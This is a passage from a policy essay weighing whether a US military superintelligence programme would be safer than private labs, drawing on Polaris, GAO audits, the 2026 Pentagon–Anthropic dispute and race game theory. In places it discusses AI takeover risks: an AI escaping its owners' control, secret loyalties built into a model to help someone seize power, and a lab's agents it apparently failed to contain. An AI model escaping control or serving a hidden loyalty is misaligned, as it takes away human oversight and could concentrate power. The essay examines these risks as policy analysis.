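Polaris was the first American missile that a submarine could launch underwater. *The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky 1972) notes that many people thought it was impossible when the Navy proposed it. The Navy set up a Special Projects Office under Rear Admiral William Raborn in November 1955, and Lockheed became the contractor for the missile. The Navy hoped to have Polaris at sea around 1963. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the Navy moved the date up to 1960 and met it. The programme also stayed within its estimated costs, according to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank.

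One explanation is that the office knew what it was doing. GAO's *Fleet Ballistic Missile Program*, a later report on Polaris and the missiles that followed it, identifies five reasons for their success:

- Funding and plans stayed stable.
- One office was responsible for the missiles from development through to their years in service.
- Key people stayed in their jobs for a long time.
- The office had its own technical expertise.
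- It was well managed, with open communication.

Four of these describe the government's side of the work, and the fifth depends on both the government and the contractor. None requires an unusual contractor. Lockheed was a large aircraft company that, unlike DuPont at Hanford, wanted to make money from the programme.

The office also had advantages that most programmes lack. It had first call on the Navy's money and staff, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy*, and in January 1958 the Pentagon gave Polaris emergency priority for funds. That much support makes it easier for a programme to keep to its budget.

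Raborn was also very good at politics. Sapolsky describes how Raborn's office protected itself in Washington by presenting Polaris as a unique weapon of vital national importance, bringing possible critics inside the programme and keeping its early technical goals modest. The first missile had a range of about 1,200 nautical miles, although the Navy had wanted 1,500. Accepting a shorter range for a few years was probably sensible, and an office with good engineers can make that choice with some confidence.

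The office became famous for a planning method called PERT, which maps every task in a project and finds the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date. The Navy's magazine, All Hands, praised it in *SP Plus PERT Gave Polaris Its Spurt* (1960). Sapolsky thought PERT was more useful for convincing outsiders that the programme was well run than for running it. This should make people wary of copying a successful programme's methods, since its managers may have promoted the ones that looked best.

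Raborn saw his job on Polaris largely as getting money and keeping outsiders away from his managers. His was a government office, though contractors have a reputation for this kind of lobbying. It worked well for Polaris because the Navy wanted a missile quickly and got one. The same skills would make an AI programme harder to stop if outsiders had good reason to think it was dangerous.

### What the auditors find now

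In July 2026 GAO reported on 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, which will cost over $2.4 trillion in total. Of the 72 major programmes with cost data, 46 had become more expensive and 16 cheaper. The average time from the start of a major programme to the first usable version had grown to more than 12 years. Another GAO report, *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), treats the waste as a fault of the whole system and not just the result of overpriced parts.

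GAO puts much of the blame on decisions the Pentagon made at the start. Of the 40 programmes it reviewed that entered a fast-track process meant to take no more than five years, 18 had begun with immature technology. Nine of the programmes that started with immature technology since 2018 made little progress in developing it. The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, began with proven technology and reached full production within five years. No proven technology exists for aligning a superintelligence, so by this standard an AI programme would be a poor candidate for the fast track.

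The new technology companies have had failures too. Microsoft, which is not a traditional arms maker, built augmented-reality headsets for soldiers under an "other transaction" agreement. Soldiers found them hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment. The Army went into production anyway, with limited evidence from realistic tests that the headsets worked, and ended up with nearly 10,000 of them in storage. In April 2025 it approved the transfer of the contract to Anduril.

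Two smaller findings in the July assessment show how a contractor can affect priorities without lobbying anyone:

- **Scarce engineers.** Raytheon, the prime contractor for a new hypersonic missile, uses one limited pool of software developers for several programmes. Officials told GAO that this can create conflicting priorities. When two customers need the same engineers, the company has a large say in who waits.
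- **Hidden costs.** On three Boeing aircraft programmes, officials could not give GAO the cost of the software because the contracts had a fixed price. A fixed price protects the government from some overruns, but it can also leave officials knowing less about the work.

Competition for staff could be a serious problem for AI. A frontier lab that served both the Pentagon and its own customers would constantly have to decide which of them got its best people, unless the contract reserved those people for the government.

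The Pentagon can stop programmes, though it often takes years. It had spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a control system for GPS satellites before the Air Force's purchasing chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. The Navy cut a new class of frigates from 20 ships to two, then planned to use $2 billion to find other work for the shipyard and to train and keep its workers. That may be money well spent if the country needs the yard later, but a contractor can still need work after the programme it was hired for ends.

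The Energy Department has had similar trouble. GAO has kept the department's contract management on its list of high-risk federal activities since 1990, largely because of weak oversight of the contractors that run its laboratories and nuclear sites. Some of these sites now take part in the Genesis Mission.

### Are contractors the problem?

The cases suggest that contractor management alone doesn't explain why programmes fail. The most useful comparison is between Polaris and Sentinel, both nuclear missiles developed by large aerospace companies whose costs the government repaid. The Navy's Polaris office had expertise, stable plans and a modest first version, while the Air Force approved Sentinel before it had settled the design of the silos. Better oversight can explain only part of the difference, because Polaris also had Cold War funding and didn't involve rebuilding hundreds of old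 facilities on land.

Lockheed's own history supports this. The company delivered Polaris early, but decades later a subsidiary of its successor was spending public money on lobbying. Different incentives explain the change more simply than a decline in the company, though a decline is possible because it had gone through a huge merger in between. The Navy wanted a missile by 1960, while the Sandia contract was about to expire and the company had a good chance of extending it without competition.

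Contractors still deserve some of the blame. Rockwell pleaded guilty to crimes, whatever the Energy Department had told it, and Sandia Corporation could have followed its contract's rules on lobbying without better supervision. A profit motive gives a company reasons to do these things that a civil servant would not have. But Cooper and Raborn, who had no profits to protect, also shaped their programmes around the need to win money and support. Replacing a contractor with government staff would remove the fee but not that pressure.

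GAO's larger survey shows that the present system performs badly. But private companies build nearly all the weapons it covers, so it can't be used to compare contractor-run programmes with state-run ones.

There is no good evidence in any of the five cases that a contractor changed the programme's purpose. This is only mildly reassuring, because audits and criminal cases are mostly about costs, delays and broken laws. A company that persuaded officials to want the wrong thing would probably leave little trace in either, because the programme would then meet its official requirements.

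The best-supported lesson is that the government needs its own experts, and it is losing them. Of the 48 programmes GAO asked about staffing, 40 reported problems such as cuts or difficulty hiring. More than 48,000 Pentagon employees, 6.3 per cent of the workforce, received approval to leave under a resignation scheme in the first half of 2025. One programme office lost 38 per cent of its core staff within a year and replaced only a third of them.

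## Would the contractor be Lockheed Martin or the AI labs?

If the US government started a superintelligence programme now, it would probably need a frontier lab to build the model. Lockheed Martin could manage such a programme or put its results into weapons, but it doesn't train frontier models. Among the Pentagon's suppliers, the newer defence companies have the most visible influence over what the military plans to buy. A lab with a model that no rival could match could have more power than any of these suppliers.

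### Who does what for the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed agreements of similar size that summer. The Pentagon therefore had four suppliers of similar products, which helped it a great deal in its later dispute with Anthropic.

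Pentagon staff can use commercial models through GenAI.mil, which the department opened in December 2025. It has 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov. Commanders use Palantir's Maven Smart System to follow battles and pick out targets. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Maven is now a "program of record", which means Palantir can expect steady, long-term funding for it. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Super Intelligence Office, once ran Project Maven, the military effort behind the system, and later worked for Amazon's cloud business. In March 2026 he presented Maven at a Palantir event.

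In July 2026 the Pentagon gave Accenture Federal Services, a consulting firm, an $821 million order to work on its War Data Platform. Accenture's staff will run data operations, connect software tools, handle cybersecurity and answer users' questions. The order is worth about four times as much as Anthropic's contract was, though it pays for a lot of routine labour.

Lockheed Martin builds AI into its weapons and uses it in its own engineering, but it relies on the same few developers as everyone else for general models. It has added general models from Meta and Google to its AI Factory, a set of development tools. In 2024 it set up a subsidiary, Astris AI, to sell these tools to other companies.

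Traditional defence contractors still receive far more Pentagon money than AI firms do. According to the Bulletin, the five largest together get about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract spending. In the last fiscal year, $5.8 billion was set aside for the Pentagon work of nine prominent AI firms, about 0.6 per cent of a budget of nearly $1 trillion.

| Company | Main AI work for the Pentagon | What it can influence |
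|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI, xAI | General models | How the models behave, and which ones the Pentagon can have |
| Palantir | The Maven Smart System | What data commanders see, and what the software makes easy to do |
| Accenture | Integration of the War Data Platform | How the Pentagon's data systems fit together |
| Anduril | Autonomous weapons | How much a weapon does without a human operator |
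| Lockheed Martin | AI inside aircraft, missiles and other weapons | How its own weapons use AI |

### Which role gives power over priorities?

A lab that trains a model decides much of how it behaves, including which requests it refuses. Officials can test the finished model, but they can't easily tell why it behaves as it does. A company that integrates the model into military software can decide what information the model receives and how its answers appear on a commander's screen. It also learns how the military works day to day.

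Palantir's position as integrator currently looks more secure than the AI labs'. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February 2026. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). Vincent reported in September that officials had nearly finished the move (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Replacing Palantir would probably take much longer, because the Pentagon would have to reconnect its data and retrain the units that use Maven.

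A superintelligence programme would be different, because the model would be the product. If one lab were a year ahead, the government couldn't switch to another without losing that lead. The labs' power therefore depends heavily on how close the competition is. In 2026 it was close enough for the Pentagon to have several alternatives.

Companies can also influence priorities by giving advice, and Palantir and Anduril have been unusually open about what they want. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, published a manifesto in 2024 calling for faster and less regulated weapons buying, and Anduril has published a manifesto of its own. The Trump administration has since adopted policies much like those they proposed, although officials of both parties had wanted faster buying for years. The Army has also commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers to advise it,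 including Sankar and people from Meta and OpenAI.

Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel, is a more direct example. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned it on 30 September 2026 to identify the military capabilities the country will need. Its co-leaders are Anduril founder Palmer Luckey, former House Speaker Newt Gingrich and Musk. Musk and Luckey run or own companies that could sell the Pentagon whatever the panel recommends. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that three watchdog groups have sued, alleging that the Pentagon broke a law requiring advisory committees to be open and balanced. MITRE, the non-profit company that runs the project, told prospective contributors that taking part would give them no advantage in winning contracts.

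On 23 November a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's messages and drafts. She did not rule that it had broken the law, according to RadarOnline's *Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Secretive Warfare Committee Under Fire* (2026). The panel's recommendations are due on 28 January 2027, and Hegseth could reject them. But the panel's co-leaders can influence priorities before there is any contract to supervise.

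Suppliers may also gain influence over the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on the same day as Project Meridian. The command, which Congress still has to authorise, would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, with its first operations due by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes its mission of "integrating the Joint Force and industry" to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly, but doesn't name any company involved. Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, is setting up the command while on leave from running the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology.

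### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon later asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow two, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

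During the negotiations the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude. It also threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and stop using its products. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the Pentagon can't do without Claude and the second that Claude is too dangerous to keep. They make more sense as ways of putting pressure on the company.

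The Pentagon chose to exclude Anthropic. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, President Trump and Hegseth acted on 27 February and 3 March to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, tell every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and ban defence contractors from doing any business with it, "even if unrelated to the military". In its petition to the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) dates Hegseth's public directive to 27 February and the formal notice to the following week.

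The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts:

- **San Francisco.** Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in late March while the case went on. In August she ruled that the designation before her was illegal, and she later made the block permanent. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation".
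- **Washington.** In April three appeals judges refused to suspend the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's need for AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the same judges upheld that designation by two to one.

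In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and forbid contractors, whether Lockheed Martin or a small software firm, to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*), but three cases are weak evidence. The court had not announced a decision by the end of November.

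### Should a supplier be able to say no?

The Pentagon argues that a company shouldn't make military policy, and that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide whether a lawful use of AI is wise. It also argues that commanders need to know their software won't refuse an order during an operation.

This concern is stronger for AI than for most weapons. Lockheed Martin has no say in where the Air Force fires a missile once it is delivered, but an AI lab builds its restrictions into the model and may change them in the next version. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the September opinion, said the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the department considered necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt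 the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law is concerned with a supplier's actions, not its motives.

Anthropic objected to mass surveillance on civil liberties grounds and did not think current models were reliable enough to run weapons on their own. It had also been open about its restrictions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in September, wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon could have ended the contract in the ordinary way and bought a different model if it disliked the company's terms.

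This is a good objection to the designation, but it does not show that the government should have accepted Anthropic's contract terms. A buyer can reasonably reject a product with restrictions it doesn't want, but punishing the seller as a security threat is much harder to justify. Judge Lin found that the government did this to make an example of a company that had criticised it.

The promise to stick to lawful uses is also weaker than it sounds. The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in its own directive, which it can rewrite. Much surveillance law predates software that can read millions of people's records at once. Anthropic was asking for limits that would hold even if the government changed its rules or interpreted the law in its own favour. A statute is probably the best place for such limits, but Congress had not passed one.

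Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, asked the appeals court to reconsider. They argued that Hegseth announced the designation before doing the review the law requires. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also warned that no company could keep its safety promises if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to a designation. Several held senior posts under Democratic presidents, but the warning doesn't depend on their politics.

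### Who set the terms?

The Pentagon won in the sense that it did not accept Anthropic's limits and Anthropic lost its Pentagon business. The Pentagon could do this because it had other suppliers, but it spent months moving classified work to other models and gave up a product that its staff had been using.

Anthropic kept its restrictions and survived, which would have been harder for a company that depended mainly on defence contracts. It also kept some government customers. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted US public-sector security teams could use Anthropic's cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on Amazon's government cloud. Organisations in an earlier trial said they had confirmed at least 129,000 software flaws in four months. Anthropic has not published how serious these were or how many the organisations have fixed.

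OpenAI's experience makes the result less clear. In July it said that its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These sound very like the limits that the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic, but the contracts may define the terms more loosely or let the Pentagon judge its own compliance. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic may also have been partly about the company's public criticism, as Judge Lin concluded. If OpenAI's description is accurate, a supplier can get limits into a contract when the buyer wants the deal and neither side has turned it into a public fight.

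Anthropic could veto two uses of its own product, but it did not choose the Pentagon's goals or try to enlarge a programme. It was more cautious than the government, whereas people who worry about contractors usually fear that a company will push the government towards something reckless. A rule that stripped suppliers of all influence over how the government uses their products would also remove this kind of restraint.

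The September ruling, if it stands, also gives the government more leverage over other suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* points out that a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers can now apply to American companies whose restrictions conflict with the military's wishes. Anthropic's petition for a rehearing calls this "virtually unchecked power", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). But using this power means losing the supplier's product, so the threat would be much less convincing against the only company able to build a superintelligence. The government might then turn back to the Defense Production Act.

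### The order on requests from Congress

Congress is one of the few outside bodies that could find out whether a contractor was steering a programme. On 20 November 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which brings the White House into contractors' dealings with it. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) quotes the main provisions. Contractors and subcontractors must:

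- immediately notify the White House and their contracting agency of any "pending or future congressional request" about their communications or work with the executive branch;
- follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency has decided are covered by executive privilege, the president's power to keep some deliberations confidential.

Agencies must coordinate with the White House and the contractor on "appropriate responses". If a company doesn't comply, agencies must consider penalties, including ending its contracts and barring it from new ones.

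The order does not define a federal contractor, and Mayer Brown advises large companies with only a little government work not to assume that they are exempt. If a congressional committee asked OpenAI next year what its Pentagon contract permits, OpenAI would therefore have to tell the White House about the question. It might then have to choose between obeying a subpoena and following an instruction from the executive branch, which is its customer.

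The administration says officials need to share sensitive information with contractors without fearing leaks. FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* quotes a warning in the order that officials would otherwise be "chilled" from sharing it. Presidents of both parties have used executive privilege against Congress, and some military information needs protection. But the order covers every contractor and any request about its federal work, however harmless the subject. It also came less than three weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The Associated Press' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026) notes that Democrats had made government contracts a top target for investigation, particularly Pentagon money going to companies linked with Trump's family.

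Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order is "clearly unconstitutional". Representative Jamie Raskin, who expects to chair the House Judiciary Committee, called it "blatantly unlawful". No court had ruled on it by the end of November. The order depends on agencies to impose it on their contractors, and the White House budget office has no deadline for telling agencies how to do so, according to Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026).

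Whatever the courts decide, the order makes contractors more dependent on the president. It could also protect them. A company whose lobbying or poor work had distorted an AI programme might welcome an instruction not to hand over its emails, especially if they would also embarrass the officials involved. Unlike Groves's project, an AI programme could be public and still keep its contractors' advice to officials secret.

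### Which companies does the worry fit?

Lockheed Martin is the least likely of these companies to decide what a superintelligence is for. Its secure sites, staff with security clearances and long experience of managing subcontractors could make it useful to such a programme, and like other contractors it would have reasons to want the work to last. But as prime contractor it would depend on a lab for the main technical decisions, much as the companies at Oak Ridge depended on university scientists for their processes.

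The worry about defence contractors fits Palantir and Anduril better today. Defence work is central to both businesses, and a surge in it made Palantir profitable in 2022. Both companies argue openly for changes in what the Pentagon buys, and Anduril's founder is helping to write the Pentagon's list of future needs. Their influence is mostly over drones, targeting software and military procurement. That matters a great deal for how the military fights, but it is a separate issue from how anyone trains a superintelligence.

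The AI labs would be the most important contractors in a superintelligence programme. For now they earn most of their money outside the Pentagon, so they have less reason than Lockheed Martin to prolong a military project. This could change if the labs merged and the government became their main customer, as Aschenbrenner expected. The merged company would then have as much reason as Lockheed Martin to prolong its programme, and officials would have no rival lab to ask for a second opinion.

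## Would military control be safer than leaving AI to private labs?

Military control would probably make it harder for another country to steal an advanced AI model. There is much less reason to think it would make developers more careful, and it would give a few people a great deal of power. It could also lead a rival such as China to sabotage or attack the project. Private control also has serious problems, and events in 2026 made some of them clearer.

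### Aschenbrenner's four arguments

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner gives four main reasons for putting superintelligence under government control. The first is theft, which he thinks almost settles the matter. In 2024 he doubted that the labs were on track to protect a superintelligence's weights even from North Korea. A start-up can't vet its staff as an intelligence agency does, or defend a data centre against an armed attack. He wants the core researchers to work under constant monitoring in rooms built for classified material, with less freedom to leave their jobs.

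*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2024) argues that the government could get much of the security benefit without taking over the labs. It could provide the security itself or set a very high standard for the companies, which would have a strong financial incentive to meet it. Military control also doesn't guarantee security, since Fuchs passed on the design of the plutonium bomb while working at a site run by the Army.

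Aschenbrenner's second argument, about the chain of command, is that the head of a lab with superintelligence could overthrow the US government without the employees' help, because AI would by then have replaced most of them. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long kept the armed forces in check. The labs' own safeguards, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days.

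But his point about employees applies just as well to soldiers. An officer's refusal can stop an illegal order only if the person giving it needs the officer to carry it out. If AI systems did most of the military's work, a president or a general could bypass the people who might refuse, and the old checks would be much weaker. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that a superintelligence would need to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Those principles would be needed even under a lawful chain of command, and nobody yet knows how to build them in reliably.

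The third argument is that a private lab that slows down would fall behind its competitors. Aschenbrenner imagines that safety tests give unclear results and somebody has to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. A single project with a lead over China could use some of that lead for testing, whereas private labs would all have to agree to wait. He thinks regulation would be too slow for such decisions, but he writes that he is not confident a government project would make these decisions competently.

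Hadshar and Davidson reply that a project set up to beat China would be politically hard to pause. Combining all the chips might well give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause. But a president who had asked Congress for trillions of dollars to win a race would have to explain why the project was pausing while ahead. Aschenbrenner's own example includes an intelligence report that China has stolen the weights and is catching up. In that situation, the general in charge would be under at least as much pressure to keep going as a chief executive.

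His last argument is that only a government can keep the peace while superintelligence arrives. It could protect the data centres, use AI to strengthen the country's defences, and organise its allies. He suggests a close alliance modelled on the secret wartime agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill to share the bomb. The alliance would offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules.

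But China would have to accept this promise from a rival that was about to become far stronger, and it might prefer to stop the project first. Much of the case against an AI Manhattan Project depends on how likely China is to make that choice.

### What 2026 showed about caution

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence against leaving the labs alone. It happened without anyone stealing OpenAI's model, so better protection against spies would not have been enough to prevent it. Outsiders have little reason to trust a company with much more capable agents if it can't contain the ones it has today.

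Some of the labs' own researchers are worried too. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. That is one person's judgement, but it is odd for a private company to take a risk that its own staff rate so highly, and the public has no vote on it.

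The labs have also shown some restraint. Anthropic, for example, delayed the public release of Mythos. But delaying a release is easier than stopping the research, because the company can still use the model itself and keep up with its rivals.

None of this shows that the armed forces would have done better. At Los Alamos the Army was much stricter about secrecy than about how scientists handled plutonium. A military laboratory might also have concealed a failure like OpenAI's, leaving other developers unable to learn from it.

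The current administration has also given little sign that it would run a cautious project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes its determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The paper also cites a New York Times report from September 2026, whose headline gave Trump's view that a smart president is all the country needs to rein in AI. Putting superintelligence under the president would therefore make safety depend largely on his judgement.

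This evidence is indirect. A president can oppose rules for private companies and still insist on strict procedures in a government laboratory, as the United States does with nuclear weapons. Trump has also asked the labs for early access to their models and signed a voluntary accord with them. A project that began now could also outlast his presidency. But Aschenbrenner says the government is needed "regardless of the Administration", so his argument has to hold even under a president who puts speed first.

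### One project or several?

Hadshar and Davidson ask whether the West should have one AGI project or several, which is a slightly different question. A single project could be civilian, and the Pentagon could in principle supervise several competing ones. But an AI Manhattan Project would almost certainly merge the labs, so most of their findings apply to it.

Merging the Western labs would probably reduce racing between them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one organisation can still compete, and regulation could slow separate labs without a merger. Competition also has some safety benefits. Rival labs look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible, and customers may choose the safer product if they can tell which one it is.

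A single project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling chips would speed up the American side, but a single project would have more bureaucracy and perhaps fewer new ideas. China might respond by merging its own labs, possibly faster than the United States could. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from.

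Hadshar and Davidson are also unsure whether a single project would be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government would protect it more. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and probably start sooner. A very large project might be easier to get into than several small ones, because it would have more staff and more buildings.

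They are most confident about the concentration of power, which a merger would increase in several ways:

- No other Western company would have the expertise to notice and expose wrongdoing by the project.
- The project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would have weaker AI.
- It would be closer to the government than any one lab is now, so the two would be less able to check each other.
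- Its leaders could more easily build in a secret loyalty, meaning that the AI appears to serve the public but would help a particular person seize power.

Congress could write rules against all of these. Hadshar and Davidson worry that such rules would only be policy, and that a powerful project could ignore them or persuade the government to drop them. Competition, by contrast, forces a company to sell its products even if no rule requires it to.

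They conclude that merging the labs is "probably net bad", mainly because of this concentration of power, but they call the note rough and say they could easily be wrong. They would change their minds if it turned out that only a single project could keep its weights safe, or that regulation could not restrain competing labs. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI at under 10 per cent. Someone who thinks it is 50 per cent could accept all their reasoning and still want one project, provided it would be more careful.

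Two years later, part of their argument looks weaker. They compared a merger with a future in which the government regulates separate labs fairly well, but in December 2026 the main federal safeguards were voluntary. That is a reason to doubt that separate labs would be safe, but it hardly justifies trusting the same government with control of all of them.

Hadshar and Davidson also reject Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project is inevitable. Rising costs should reduce the number of labs, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make money. The government can also get involved through contracts and partnerships, as it already does.

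### Why racing could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman don't try to show that superintelligence is close or especially hard to control. They take the beliefs of people who want to race and argue that those beliefs make a race a bad idea. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. For that, it would have to produce a sudden leap in military power and defeat the other side's nuclear deterrent.
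2. Any rival that understood this would see the project as a threat to its survival, and might attack before the project was finished.
3. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power would also be a threat to its owner if it escaped control. The sudden leap would leave very little time to work out how to control it.
4. If it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it would have the same decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country.
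5. Each country would therefore be better off if neither of them raced.

Supporters of a race have given China reasons to believe the second step. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Aschenbrenner wrote of "complete dominance". A Chinese official could reasonably worry after reading these statements.

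Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could avoid the danger of attack in only three ways. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it would need enormous data centres. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning and so have no reason to attack, but then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the large lead that was supposed to give it time for careful testing.

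Security is the military's greatest strength as a guardian of AI, but it could make war more likely. If China can't steal the project's work, it can no longer hope to catch up, and an attack becomes its main remaining option. Weaker security wouldn't solve the problem, because China could then steal the work and eliminate the lead.

Many people would agree that a race is dangerous and still say that it is unavoidable, because each side will cheat if the other holds back. This is the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman reply that the situation is a "trust dilemma", in which each side wants to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. They illustrate it with payoffs like these, where the first number in each cell is the value to the United States and the second the value to China:

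| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| The United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their printed table has the 0 and the 2 the other way round. Holding back would then be best whatever the other side did, which contradicts their own description.)

The payoffs show how much trust each side would need. Suppose the United States thinks there is a probability *p* that China will hold back:

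Value of holding back = 10*p*

Value of racing = 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better if 10*p* is more than 1 + *p*, that is, if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing while the other side holds back. If that value were 9, the United States would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that China would hold back before doing so itself. If it were above 10, the United States would race even if it were certain that China would not, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is largely about what winning would be worth. Someone who expects a superintelligence to obey its makers, and trusts those makers with it, will put the value high. Katzke and Futerman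 put it low because they think the winner could lose control of the system or lose its democracy.

They also give an example in which building superintelligence is the rational choice for a government that cares only about its own survival. The government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds the system. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. It accepts the smaller risk, even though human extinction is one of the possible results. An agreement with inspections could change this decision by reducing the chance that China builds one to below 10 per cent.

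The weakest part of the argument today is the claim that inspections could work. Katzke and Futerman think arms control succeeds when inspectors can easily tell the banned weapon from civilian technology and the economy doesn't depend on the weapon. They expected a superintelligence project to meet both conditions, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would be using its product yet. But by late 2026, companies were training the most capable models in enormous data centres and selling them to millions of customers. Inspectors can find those buildings by satellite, but they can't tell from the images whether the next model will be a better office assistant or something much more dangerous.

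Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme meant to win a race could instead start one. The Manhattan Project had itself raced a German bomb project that barely existed. China's intentions are hard to judge from outside, and they could change quickly if the United States appeared to be pulling ahead.

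### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on the danger of attack. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang works for Meta.

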